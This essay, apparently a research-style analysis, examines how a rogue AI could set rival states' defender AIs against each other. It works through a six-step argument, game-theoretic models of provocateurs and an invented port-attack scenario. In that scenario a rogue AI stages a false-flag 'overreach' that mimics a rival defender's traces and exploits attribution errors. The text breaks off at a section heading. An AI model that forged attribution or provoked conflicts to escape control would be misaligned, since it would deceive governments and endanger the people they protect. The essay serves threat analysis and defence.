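# How a rogue AI could exploit mutual suspicion among rival defenders

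## The problem and the argument in six steps

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals outside anyone's control and against the interests of the people it affects. It might be a model that copied itself out of the laboratory that trained it, or one that a company deployed for ordinary work and that then acquired money, computing power and access nobody meant it to have. An obvious way for states and firms to counter such systems is to use more AI. A defender AI, or defender, is a system that a state or firm deploys to detect, block or disable hostile systems, including rogue AI. A modest defender watches its owner's network, while a more ambitious one would search many networks and shut down the hostile systems it finds.

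Problems begin when several defenders belong to owners who do not trust one another. Scholars of international politics call this the security dilemma. The steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so both arm or act from fear. For example, a government worried about invasion might move tanks to its border. The neighbouring government can see the tanks but cannot tell why they are there, so it moves up its own, which gives the first government more reason to fear than it had at the start. This can happen even if neither government wants a war. The dilemma is worst when defensive equipment looks the same from outside as offensive equipment and moving first brings a large advantage.

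A rogue AI might be able to exploit that fear. No AI system is known to have framed one state or firm to deceive another. The reasons to take the possibility seriously come from human provocateurs, formal models, and what AI agents have done in other settings.

### The hope that defenders will outnumber rogues

Many people who work on AI risk count on defenders. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagines a leading AI company that expects to build extremely powerful systems within a year. Going ahead risks creating systems with dangerous aims, while holding back risks letting someone less careful deploy dangerous systems instead. Part of his answer is what he calls "hardening", one of a family of strategies often called defensive deployment. The company spreads safe systems widely through the economy, where they find and patch the security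 holes a rogue would use, help governments watch for signs of trouble, and compete with the rogue for money and influence. That competition lowers the rogue's chance of success and perhaps its readiness to try.

Karnofsky adds the condition that the safe systems and the people and resources behind them must together be at least as powerful as the less safe systems that others might deploy. He expects this threshold to keep changing, and hardening to allow time for the next round of safer and stronger systems.

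A more confident version of the hope is that a rogue's absolute power matters little. Societies already live with criminals, terrorists and hostile regimes because they put far more into policing and defence than those groups put into attack. AI lets each side do more with its resources, so defenders should keep their advantage as long as well-behaved systems have much more intelligence at their disposal than badly behaved ones. On this view, people could survive even a superintelligent rogue if enough equally capable systems opposed it.

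The standard reply is that some attacks may take far fewer resources to launch than to stop. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) develop this into what they call the single domain theorem: if an attacker can win in one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, then the defenders' successes in every other domain won't prevent it.

Both the hope and this reply make the large assumption that the defenders are one side whose strengths can be added up. Suppose two defenders each have a strength of ten, and each keeps six in reserve against the other. Together they can use only eight against a rogue, rather than twenty. A rogue with a strength of nine would be badly outmatched against twenty but slightly ahead against eight. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how distrust can reduce the defenders' usable strength before any fighting starts.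 If the two defenders start disabling each other, the total falls further.

### Defenders must obey the law

Barten and Martin also identify a legal handicap for defenders. The defenders they describe do what their operators intend, and the operators are people or organisations that courts can hold liable, so in practice these defenders cannot work outside the law. A rogue AI can copy itself onto any server it breaks into, pay people with money from hacked accounts, and manipulate others into helping. Defenders have advantages too, including lawful funds, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Barten and Martin leave open whether these make up for the handicap.

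How tight the handicap is depends on what kind of body runs the defender. Barten and Martin distinguish five.

| Legal form | Where it may act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI security company | Its clients' own servers | Few legal options beyond them |
| AI police | One state's territory | Must wait until a system breaks a law |
| AI army | Abroad, under the law of war | Other states may see its actions as acts of war |
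| AI security service | At home or abroad, in secret | Discovery could lead to escalation |
| AI sovereign | Wherever the state's constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

If the rogue AI is on a server in another country, the security company and the police cannot reach it. The army and the security service can, but a foreign government may well see their action as an attack. The problem is worse if the suspect system's owners deny that it is rogue. Barten and Martin allow for this, noting that an owner may see no threat where those running the defences see one. A state that switches off another country's AI system over its owner's objections will have trouble convincing others that it acted in the public interest.

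This is a conceptual essay, reportedly written with AI help for about half of it, and it contains no evidence of how courts or governments would treat a real defender. It probably overstates the handicap in one respect. Intelligence services routinely break foreign law, so a state that badly wanted to remove a rogue AI abroad would often do so even if it was illegal. But rivals have reason to fear a defender that ignores borders.

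Defenders already face a smaller version of the handicap because suppliers, rather than laws, restrict AI models to keep attackers from using them. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* relays a Reuters report that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, for forensic work after an intrusion in July 2026 because more locked-down American models had proved less useful.

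### Why a defender looks like a weapon

To disable a hostile system, a defender has to find the machine it runs on, get into that machine, and stop something there from working. An attacker takes the same steps and uses the same knowledge. Someone who finds a software flaw can patch it, but can also use it to break into any machine that hasn't been patched yet. A defender may say its own system is for defence, but a rival government can't check what instructions that system will be given later. Tanks take days to move and satellites can count them, whereas an operator can point software at a new target in minutes without any visible change. A cautious rival will therefore plan around what the defender could do, and a defender able to stop a rogue AI could also do the rival a great deal of harm.

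The closest thing to a real test came on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as exceptionally strong at cybersecurity, and said it would not release the model to the public. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic gave a limited version to partners for "defensive security work" under a programme named Project Glasswing. The named partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American.

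The Chinese reaction built up over several months. Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model* relays a New York Times report that an employee of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives for access at a conference in Singapore, and that the request alarmed the White House. In June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign entity. The government later eased the order. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* cites unnamed sources who said that by August, officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and were asking why Anthropic denied them to China for normal purposes. The sources also said that Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers, but was preparing responses in case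 Washington moved against Chinese ones.

Then in September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure and of a new phase of "AI versus AI". The capability alone was enough to worry him, and as Alexander Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), concluded that Beijing was entering its AI talks with Washington with rivalry in mind, and did not regard AI safety as a shared humanitarian mission.

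Beijing also worries about rogue AI. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists "loss of control" as a core risk. Realtid notes that the 2024 version already acknowledged that future systems might acquire resources, replicate themselves and seek power. One government can hold both fears at once, and a rogue AI could exploit that combination.

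America's allies had milder complaints. The Europeans seem to have worried more about dependence than attack. Of eight European national cyber agencies whose officials spoke to Politico in April, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and its head spoke of consequences for national and European sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 in September, after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside companies' systems. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

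The episode supports a fairly narrow claim, that a "defensive" label and a list of vetted users did little to reassure a rival who was not on the list. Mythos is a general model that defenders use, not a standing system that hunts other people's software. As minister of state security, Chen has his own reasons to emphasize foreign threats, and he did not mention China's offensive cyber operations. Nobody came close to retaliating, and Beijing wanted a "win-win" outcome from the talks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Chinese developers have since cut back the offensive abilities of their new models, while their government has drafted an export ban on AI attack tools. That could be restraint, but an analyst they quote says Beijing increasingly treats these capabilities as strategic assets to keep under tighter control.

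### The six steps

The argument that a rogue AI could exploit this suspicion runs as follows.

1. **Rivals field defenders whose purpose they cannot confirm.** The reaction to Mythos is an early and partial instance. The full version needs defenders that act beyond their owners' networks.
2. **Each is readier to strike when it expects the other to.** Economists call actions with this property strategic complements. The property is not guaranteed. Some governments answer expected aggression by backing away, and with two of those the argument would stop here.
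3. **A hidden third party can make an event look like the rival's act, or leave its cause unclear.** Everything here turns on attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack and with what confidence. A perfect forgery is unnecessary if investigators stay unsure for longer than their governments are willing to wait.
4. **The rivals then retaliate or stop cooperating.** Retaliation could come from officials or from defenders acting on standing orders, and at the extreme it would bring a catalytic war, the strategists' term for a war between two powers that a third party sets off. Refusing to cooperate takes much less. Someone only has to leave a request unanswered.
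5. **The rogue ends up better off than if it had stayed quiet.** This is less obvious than it may seem, because frightened defenders also search harder and lock down networks, and a well-hidden system might do best to stay hidden. On the other side, Barten and Martin argue that a system facing certain deletion has reason to take a bet at long odds.
6. **Some AI systems will have the ability and the inclination.** The rogue must be able to break in, cover its tracks and judge how two governments will react, and it must also have aims that make the effort worthwhile. A system that does all this on a human's orders is a different problem, a familiar kind of sabotage with better tools.

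Long arguments of this kind are weaker than they feel. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the steps before it, all six would hold about 12 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure is 53 per cent. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and two considerations raise the risk. Several rogue systems might try, or one might try repeatedly, and the defenders would have to stay calm every time. People could also get hurt even if step 5 is false, because a rogue that wrongly believes it will gain can still start the trouble.

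### Three routes through one port

In this invented example, two rival states, Arvia and Belmor, each run a defender. Arvia's largest container port depends on a control system that directs its cranes. A rogue AI is running in a third country on servers it rents with stolen money, and both defenders have begun to detect traces of it.

The rogue's boldest option is **staged overreach**, a false flag (an act meant to be blamed on someone else) that makes a rival's defender appear to have gone beyond defence. The rogue breaks into the port's control system, stops the cranes, and leaves behind code and network traces that resemble the known habits of Belmor's defender. To Arvia's investigators, it looks as if Belmor's defender crossed the border while hunting for something and shut down a civilian port. The story is believable because Belmor does have a defender that could do this, and Arvia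 would expect Belmor to deny responsibility whether or not its defender was to blame.

The next step may be **retaliation**. Arvia's defender, or the officers who command it, disables the servers from which Belmor's defender operates. This attack is real, and Belmor can prove it. Belmor responds, and from then on each side is reacting to things the other has actually done, so the rogue doesn't need to do anything more. Even without the forged traces, Arvia might have drawn the same conclusion if the cranes had stopped for no clear reason during a tense week.

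The last route is **shelter**, which works even if nobody retaliates. Suppose Belmor's analysts suspect the rented servers and ask Arvia for the port's logs to confirm it. Arvia refuses because the logs would show Belmor, a suspected attacker, how the port's network fits together. Since Arvia has the logs and Belmor has the address, neither can make the case to the third country that hosts the servers, and the rogue keeps renting them.

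Some routes depend on more of the six steps than others. Staged overreach needs all of them, including a rogue that can forge another system's habits and wants to. Retaliation can start from an accident. Shelter requires little more than the first step and a refusal to share evidence, and a rogue could benefit from it without planning anything or knowing that Arvia and Belmor are rivals.

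## How a third party can push two wary rivals into conflict

Step 2 of the argument is that each rival is more willing to strike when it expects the other to. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) built a game in which this may or may not be true, then added an outsider who wants conflict. The outsider has no weapons and can only choose whether to make a public gesture. Baliga and Sjöström asked whether that alone could turn peace into conflict. Their examples come mostly from South Asia and the Middle East.

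### The game without an outsider

Two decision makers, one in each country, choose simultaneously between a hawkish action and a dovish one. The hawkish action might be sending soldiers to a disputed area, bargaining hard or starting a war. For Arvia and Belmor, it might be sending a defender into the other state's networks, and the dovish action would be keeping it at home. Acting hawkishly has a cost, c, which varies between decision makers, and each knows only their own. The cost is lower for a leader who half wants a fight than for one who dreads it.

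Each side's payoff depends on both choices:

| Own choice | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −c | µ − c |
| Dovish | −d | 0 |

Here µ is the gain from being aggressive towards someone who isn't, and d is the loss from being caught unprepared. Both are positive, so each side always prefers a dovish rival.

Suppose a side thinks its rival will be hawkish with probability p. Its expected payoff is −c + µ(1 − p) from being hawkish and −pd from being dovish, so it should be hawkish when the difference, µ − c + (d − µ)p, is positive. If d is larger than µ, the difference grows as p grows, and the actions are strategic complements, as step 2 requires. If d is smaller than µ, the difference shrinks as p grows, and a side that expects aggression does better to back away. Economists call these actions strategic substitutes.

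Since a higher cost always makes aggression less attractive, each side has a cutoff and is hawkish only if its cost is at or below it. Let F(x) be the probability that a side's cost is x or less. If the rival's cutoff is x, the rival is hawkish with probability F(x), and the best cutoff in reply is

Γ(x) = µ + (d − µ)F(x).

The game is in equilibrium when each side's cutoff is the best reply to the other's. Because the two sides are alike, this happens where x = Γ(x).

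As an invented example, let µ = 2 and d = 6, and let each side's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, so that F(x) = x/10 and Γ(x) = 2 + 0.4x. Whatever it expects its rival to do, a side is hawkish if its cost is below 2 and dovish if its cost is above 6. Sides with costs in between, which Baliga and Sjöström call coordination types, want to do whatever the rival does.

Most of these in-between sides would be happy with peace, but some are hawkish anyway. A fifth of possible rivals have costs below 2, and the risk of meeting one is enough to make every side with a cost up to 2.8 hawkish. That raises the risk for everybody else, which pushes the cutoff for being hawkish up to 3.12, then 3.25, and so on in smaller steps. Reassurance spreads in the same way from the high-cost end. Two fifths of possible rivals are certain to be dovish, so sides with costs above 4.4 can be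 dovish too, followed by those above 3.76 and then 3.50. Both processes converge on 3.33, the solution of x = 2 + 0.4x.

Each side is therefore hawkish a third of the time. Both are dovish with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44, and both are hawkish with probability 0.11. In the remaining cases only one side is hawkish. The equilibrium is unique provided that costs are spread widely enough, which means their density must stay below 1/(d − µ). Here the density is 0.1 and the limit is 0.25.

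### Adding a provocateur

The provocateur in the paper is an extremist with influence in one of the countries, here Arvia. It benefits when Arvia is hawkish but, like Arvia, prefers Belmor to be dovish. It knows Arvia's cost but not Belmor's, and everyone knows what it wants. Before the two countries choose, it decides whether to make a provocative public gesture.

Baliga and Sjöström had in mind Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which they say helped spark the Second Intifada. They were also thinking of attacks on India by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. After militants attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilized, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

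A provocation by a known troublemaker can still work because the troublemaker is selective. If Arvia is going to be hawkish anyway, or is too peaceful to be provoked, a provocation just makes Belmor more hostile, which the troublemaker doesn't want. It has a reason to act only when a provocation will turn Arvia hawkish. Belmor understands this, so when it sees a provocation, it concludes that Arvia is about to turn hawkish and prepares to do the same. Arvia expects that reaction and turns hawkish because of it, which makes each side's fear of the other correct.

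The new cutoffs in the example come from four steps:

1. After a provocation, Belmor is certain that Arvia will be hawkish. Its cutoff rises to d, which is 6, so it is hawkish with probability 0.6.
2. Arvia's best reply to that probability is a cutoff of 2 + 4 × 0.6, or 4.4.
3. If no provocation comes, let Arvia's cutoff be y and Belmor's be x. Arvia's best reply is y = 2 + 0.4x. Belmor knows that Arvia's cost is either below y or above 4.4, because the provocateur would have acted on anything in between. The chance that Arvia is hawkish is therefore 0.1y/(0.56 + 0.1y), and Belmor's best reply is x = 2 + 4 × 0.1y/(0.56 + 0.1y).
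4. Putting the first of these equations into the second gives x² + 13x − 58 = 0. The positive solution is x = 3.51, which makes y = 3.41.

As a check, substituting y = 3.41 into step 3 gives a 0.378 chance that Arvia is hawkish, and 2 + 4 × 0.378 is 3.51, as it should be. Baliga and Sjöström also give a condition under which this is the only equilibrium where the gesture has any effect. For costs spread evenly between 0 and 10, (10 − d) × 10 must be larger than (d − µ) × d, which holds here because 40 is larger than 24.

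| Outcome | No provocateur | With a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| Both dovish | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Both hawkish | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Only Arvia hawkish | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Only Belmor hawkish | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Peace now requires Arvia's cost to be above 4.4 and Belmor's to be above 3.51, which has a probability of 0.56 × 0.649, or 0.363. Mutual hostility can arise without a provocation, with probability 0.341 × 0.351, or 0.120, and after one, with probability 0.0995 × 0.6, or 0.060. The total probability of mutual hostility is about 0.18.

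The provocateur acts only about one time in ten, but when it does, peace is impossible. Suppose Arvia's cost is 4. Without a provocateur, it stays dovish and loses 2 on average. With one, it turns hawkish and loses 3.2, which is still better than the 3.6 it would have lost by staying dovish. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of decision maker on both sides would be better off without the provocateur, including the most hawkish leaders in the provocateur's own country.

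The result also holds if gestures carry a penalty for the provocateur, as long as the penalty isn't too large. If the provocateur gains 1 unit whenever Arvia is hawkish, it would give up as much as about 3.9 units to tip a wavering Arvia into being hawkish. This matters for a rogue AI because breaking into a port takes resources and carries risk.

### Why a quiet provocateur also raises tension

Even in the nine cases in ten where no provocation comes, the chance of peace is 0.40, below the 0.44 that the two sides would have if the provocateur didn't exist.

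Baliga and Sjöström explain this with the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. Belmor knows that the provocateur would have acted if Arvia had been wavering, so when nothing happens, Belmor can rule out a wavering Arvia. But a wavering Arvia would have stayed dovish if left alone. Because some of the peaceful possibilities have been ruled out, Belmor becomes slightly more hawkish, and Arvia does the same in response.

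This effect is small in the example, where provocations account for about 0.066 of the total 0.081 fall in the chance of peace. It also requires both sides to know that a well-informed provocateur exists. If they think the provocateur may know nothing about Arvia, they learn less from its silence and stay calmer. Peace is then more likely without a provocation, so a well-informed provocateur acts more often. A rogue AI might have this effect by keeping quiet if both governments knew it was at large, but not if nobody had noticed it.

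### Why the rivals cannot simply ignore it

People often argue that terrorism works only if its victims react as the terrorists hope, so victims should refuse to react. In the game, refusing to react would help a great deal. After a provocation, both sides know that Arvia's cost is between 3.41 and 4.4, so Arvia would prefer peace if it could trust Belmor. If both agreed to stay calm, Belmor would be hawkish only if its cost were below 2, and the probability of peace would rise from zero to 0.8.

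Baliga and Sjöström give several reasons why the two sides may not manage this. If Belmor unexpectedly proposes to let the matter drop, Arvia may suspect that Belmor is a committed hawk trying to catch it off guard. Even without that suspicion, Arvia would learn nothing from the proposal, because every type of rival wants the other side to be dovish, so a peaceful Belmor and an aggressive one would make the same appeal. An incident channel would have the same problem if the two sides used it only to exchange assurances. But in a 2004 paper, the same economists found that when there is no provocateur, rivals can sometimes reduce the risk of conflict by exchanging messages.

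Domestic politics is a harder obstacle. A leader who doesn't react to a provocation can look weak, and Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis. They model this pressure as a reward, R, that Belmor's leader receives for being hawkish after a provocation. If R is larger than d − µ, and costs are distributed suitably, no calm outcome can sustain itself after a provocation. For the proof to apply in the example, R would have to be more than 4, twice the gain from catching a dovish rival off guard, and costs would have to span a wider range than 0 to 10. A government whose main port has just stopped working may well face political pressure that strong.

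Without such a reward, the game always has another equilibrium in which everybody ignores the provocateur. If Arvia is sure that Belmor will ignore the provocation, Arvia has no reason to respond either. The paper therefore shows that a provocation can work between rational rivals, but is certain to work only under fairly strong political pressure. The outcome depends a lot on habit, because rivals who have ignored past incidents have grounds to expect each other to ignore the next one.

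In *Collusion Among Adversaries*, Malis (2025) examines a related problem that he calls the puzzle of provocation. If one side benefits from provoking the other, why would the other side benefit from being provoked? In his model, a leader wants to fight but needs support from voters, a legislature or an ally, who would prefer peace and will back the leader only if the foreign rival seems hostile. The leader provokes the rival, and the rival mobilizes because preparing reduces its losses in a war that is coming anyway. The mobilization also gives the leader the missing evidence of hostility, so the two enemies in effect cooperate to win over those who were reluctant to fight. His cases include the Ems Dispatch, the telegram behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

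In Malis's model, the provocateur is one of the two rivals, whereas a rogue AI would be a third party. The model is still useful because it suggests that a government might welcome a provocation. Some officials in Arvia, for example, may want a tougher policy toward Belmor but lack the votes or the budget for it. An incident at the port would help their case, so they would have little reason to question it closely.

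### Whom the victim blames

Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, study when extremists succeed in using violence to wreck a peace process, with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as their main case. In their model, the violence works by exploiting mistrust between the moderates on the two sides. It is most likely to succeed when the victims think the other side's moderates were strong enough to stop the attack, because they then trust those moderates less for letting it happen. If the victims think the moderates are too weak to control their extremists, an attack is weaker evidence of what the moderates want, and it is more likely to fail.

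Belmor might reassure people by announcing that its defender never acts without approval from a senior officer. But if Arvia believes that, it will also believe that any act it traces to the defender was Belmor's policy. The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI that escaped from a Belmor laboratory and attacks under its own name. Arvia would ask whether Belmor could have shut it down, and Belmor would look worse if it had excellent engineers than if it were plainly struggling. This extrapolates from a model about human militants, but governments do often judge each other by what they fail to prevent.

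In Baliga and Sjöström's account of the 2008 Mumbai attack, Indian officials clearly distinguished Pakistan's civilian government, which they thought was uninvolved, from the ISI, but tension still rose. If they are right, a provocation can do harm even when the victim correctly identifies who was behind it.

### When expected aggression makes a rival back down

The provocateur has influence only when Arvia's and Belmor's actions are strategic complements. If they are strategic substitutes, anything that made Belmor more hawkish would make Arvia more dovish, which is the opposite of what the provocateur wants, so it would never make the gesture. In that case, a pacifist outsider has influence instead. It can hold a peace rally that persuades Arvia to back down but also makes Belmor bolder.

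Baliga and Sjöström cite the years before the First World War as the standard example of a spiral of fear, and the failure to deter Hitler as the standard example of aggression that feeds on weakness. Real conflicts may not fit either pattern. They cite research by Jaeger and Paserman on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. The provocateur still has influence if there is a small chance that Belmor is the sort of rival that backs down, but not if that chance is large, because Arvia then has much less to fear.

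Defenders are complements if the loss from being caught unprepared (d) is greater than the gain from a surprise attack (µ). It plausibly is, because a state that loses its defender is exposed to every other hostile system as well as to its rival, while the rival gains only a temporary advantage. But operators can often restore software from backups, which would make d small. Any figures for µ and d would be guesses today, and the answer could easily differ between pairs of states.

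The closest existing argument is about a bigger decision, whether the United States and China are bound to race each other to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is a trust dilemma, in which each state would race only if it expected the other to. Racing brings risks of great-power war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so each state would prefer restraint as long as the other also held back. Many people assume instead that it would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

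A provocateur can do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides are already hostile. It can provoke conflict only in a trust dilemma, where peace is possible but depends on what each side believes. Katzke and Futerman's more hopeful reading is that the rivals face a trust dilemma, which is also the situation in which a rogue AI could do damage.

How much damage a provocateur can do depends on how much the two sides value cooperation. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back as long as it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so a provocateur would have to persuade it that the other was almost 90 per cent likely to race. These payoffs are a special case of Baliga and Sjöström's game, with µ = 1, d = 10 and a cost of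 9 on both sides. In the port example, the wavering types of Arvia are much easier to provoke, because they turn hawkish when the chance that Belmor is hawkish reaches between 35 and 60 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman draw the same lesson in general terms. The more both sides stand to lose from racing, the less certain each needs to be about the other, so even imperfect inspection could support an agreement. But most of their reasons for optimism don't apply to defenders. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that rivals could see being built, and it could be kept separate from ordinary commerce. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control to fail for AI in general, because military and civilian systems look almost the same and states will use AI throughout their economies. An inspector who learned enough to confirm that a system was harmless might also learn how to attack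 it. Defenders seem to belong in this harder category. They also have less at stake, since losing some servers is less serious than losing control of a superintelligence, and lower stakes make cooperation easier to upset.

### A hidden provocateur that wants both sides hostile

Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur differs from the rogue AI of the six steps in what it wants, what it knows and whether anyone knows about it.

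The provocateur in the original game wants only Arvia to be hawkish and would like Belmor to stay calm, but a rogue AI that hoped to keep two defenders busy with each other would probably want both to be hostile. Belmor learns something from a provocation in the original game because the provocateur holds back when Arvia isn't wavering. A rogue that wanted both sides hostile would never hold back. If everyone knew that, its provocations would carry no information about Arvia, and rational rivals would ignore them. The paper contains the mirror-image result that, under complements, a peacemaker who always wants both sides dovish has no effect because it always sends the same message.

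People may not be as rational as the theory assumes. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) had 200 participants in Mexico City play a version of the game for money. In some sessions, a third player who knew one side's cost sent a public message before the other two chose. This player was either a provocateur or a peacemaker, and the participants knew which. The theory predicted that provocateurs would send a hawkish message only when they saw a cost in the middle range, which would be about 11 per cent of the time. But they sent one about half the time, with no clear relation to the cost they saw.

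Those messages conveyed no useful information, but the players responded to them anyway. Hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely, largely regardless of what the sender stood to gain. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages acted as focal points, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. When two people are trying to guess what the other will do, anything that draws attention to one option can lead them both to choose it.

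The experiment weakens the case that provocateurs succeed by clever use of private knowledge. The provocateur's presence also didn't raise hostility overall. Players were hawkish 33.8 per cent of the time with a provocateur and 36.4 per cent without any third party, a difference that could easily be chance. But about half the provocateurs' messages were dovish and had a calming effect, and a rogue AI would have no reason to send those. The players also had only a few dollars at stake, and the messages were single letters on a screen, so the result is at most a hint about how officials would react to a port shutdown.

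Another difference is that the provocateur in the main model knows how close Arvia is to turning hawkish, while a rogue AI might not, unless it had been reading the government's messages. Baliga and Sjöström show that a provocateur without this knowledge does best when tension is already high. In an example where µ = 2 and d = 6 again, the provocateur gains 1 unit when Arvia is hawkish, and a provocation makes each side 10 percentage points more likely to be hawkish. If both sides start at 10 per cent, the provocateur loses 0.18 on average, because the most likely bad result is an aggressive Belmor facing a passive Arvia. If both start at 60 per cent, it gains 0.22. A rogue AI that wanted both sides hostile wouldn't mind Belmor being aggressive while Arvia stayed passive, so it would have less reason to wait for a crisis.

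For a third party trying to provoke a conflict, staying hidden matters most. Baliga and Sjöström remark in their conclusion that provocateurs gain extra power when others can't tell their actions from those of a country's leaders. Their example is the American naval patrols that returned to the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965, which according to Daniel Ellsberg were meant to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. The North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell whether the highest levels of the American government had approved the patrols. The paper doesn't model this situation, but its cutoff rule gives a rough sense of how large the effect could be.

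Suppose the cranes stop at Arvia's port and nobody knows that a rogue AI exists. Arvia assigns probability q to Belmor's defender having done it. If it did, Belmor is certainly hawkish; if not, Belmor is hawkish a third of the time, as before. The chance that Belmor is hawkish is then q + (1 − q)/3. An open provocateur could raise Arvia's cutoff to 4.4, which corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of a hawkish Belmor. The hidden rogue has the same effect when q is 0.4. So Arvia can think Belmor is probably innocent and still react as strongly as it would to the most effective open provocation. If Belmor sees how alarmed Arvia is and prepares for an attack, the danger grows.

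The calculation assumes that Arvia has to choose straight away. With time to investigate, it might lower q, or find the forgery and learn that somebody wants it to fight Belmor. A hidden provocateur avoids an open one's problem of being ignored, but it has to keep its victim suspicious enough of the rival until the victim acts. Baliga and other co-authors modelled this attribution problem separately in 2020.

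## Staged attacks that seem to come from a rival's defender

When the cranes stop at Arvia's port, the traces point to Belmor's defender. In this example, a rogue AI left those traces, so the incident is staged overreach. Arvia's investigators don't know that, and they have at least four possible explanations to consider.

| Explanation | What stopped the cranes | Whom Arvia suspects at first |
|---|---|---|
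| Accident | A fault in the port's own software | Perhaps Belmor, if the week is tense |
| Real overreach | Belmor's defender, going beyond its orders | Belmor |
| Unattributed attack | An attacker who hid but framed nobody | Whomever Arvia distrusted already |
| Staged overreach | A third party posing as Belmor's defender | Belmor |

Arvia would learn very little from a denial by Belmor. Even if Belmor's defender really had overreached, Belmor's leaders might not know it yet, so their denial might be sincere.

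Each new piece of evidence should bring investigators closer to the truth when an attacker has merely hidden its identity. Staged overreach is harder to investigate because the attacker wants Arvia to blame Belmor and may have planted the first evidence that investigators find.

### Why the story would be believable

A false flag is more likely to work if the victim already finds the story plausible. If the traces at the port pointed to Belmor's weather service, investigators would immediately suspect a trick. But Belmor's defender exists to enter machines and disable hostile software, so Arvia only has to believe that the defender disabled the wrong software, not that Belmor has decided to attack.

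The defender's ordinary work could also make it look guilty. If it searches foreign networks for rogue AI, it may have scanned the seaport's network a week before the attack. Investigators would then find real evidence of the scan alongside false evidence that the defender stopped the cranes.

Belmor's one advantage is that it should have records of everything its defender did, but Arvia can't be sure that Belmor hasn't edited them. Belmor also has a good reason to withhold complete records, since they would show Arvia how to evade the defender. A secretive owner will therefore find it hard to prove that its defender wasn't responsible for the attack.

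### Three ways to get attribution wrong

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a country that several others might attack. They call that country the defender, but "victim" is clearer here. The game runs like this:

1. At most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. Only the attacker knows how much it would gain.
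2. The victim receives a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the event, such as which systems the attacker chose, where the servers were, and the language and style of any malicious code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened.
3. The victim decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

Retaliation is worth y to the victim if the suspect is guilty and y − 1 if the suspect is innocent. If the victim believes that the suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliation has an expected value of y − (1 − β), so the victim should retaliate only if β is above 1 − y, its retaliation threshold. A threshold of 0.8 means that y is 0.2, so the victim gains 0.2 by punishing the right suspect and loses 0.8 by punishing the wrong one. A government that feared starting a war by mistake would have a higher threshold.

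The victim can make three kinds of error. In a **false alarm**, it perceives an attack that never happened. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database. In fact, Michigan's state party had hired hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

In a **detection failure**, the victim misses an attack. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm.

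**Misidentification** means blaming the wrong attacker. After hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee's servers in 2016, suspicion first fell on a lone Romanian who called himself Guccifer 2.0. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had been posing as him.

Staged overreach is misidentification that someone causes on purpose. The other two errors could still help a rogue AI. A false alarm at the port might start the same quarrel without any effort by the AI, and a detection failure would give it time to prepare.

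### Whom a forger would imitate

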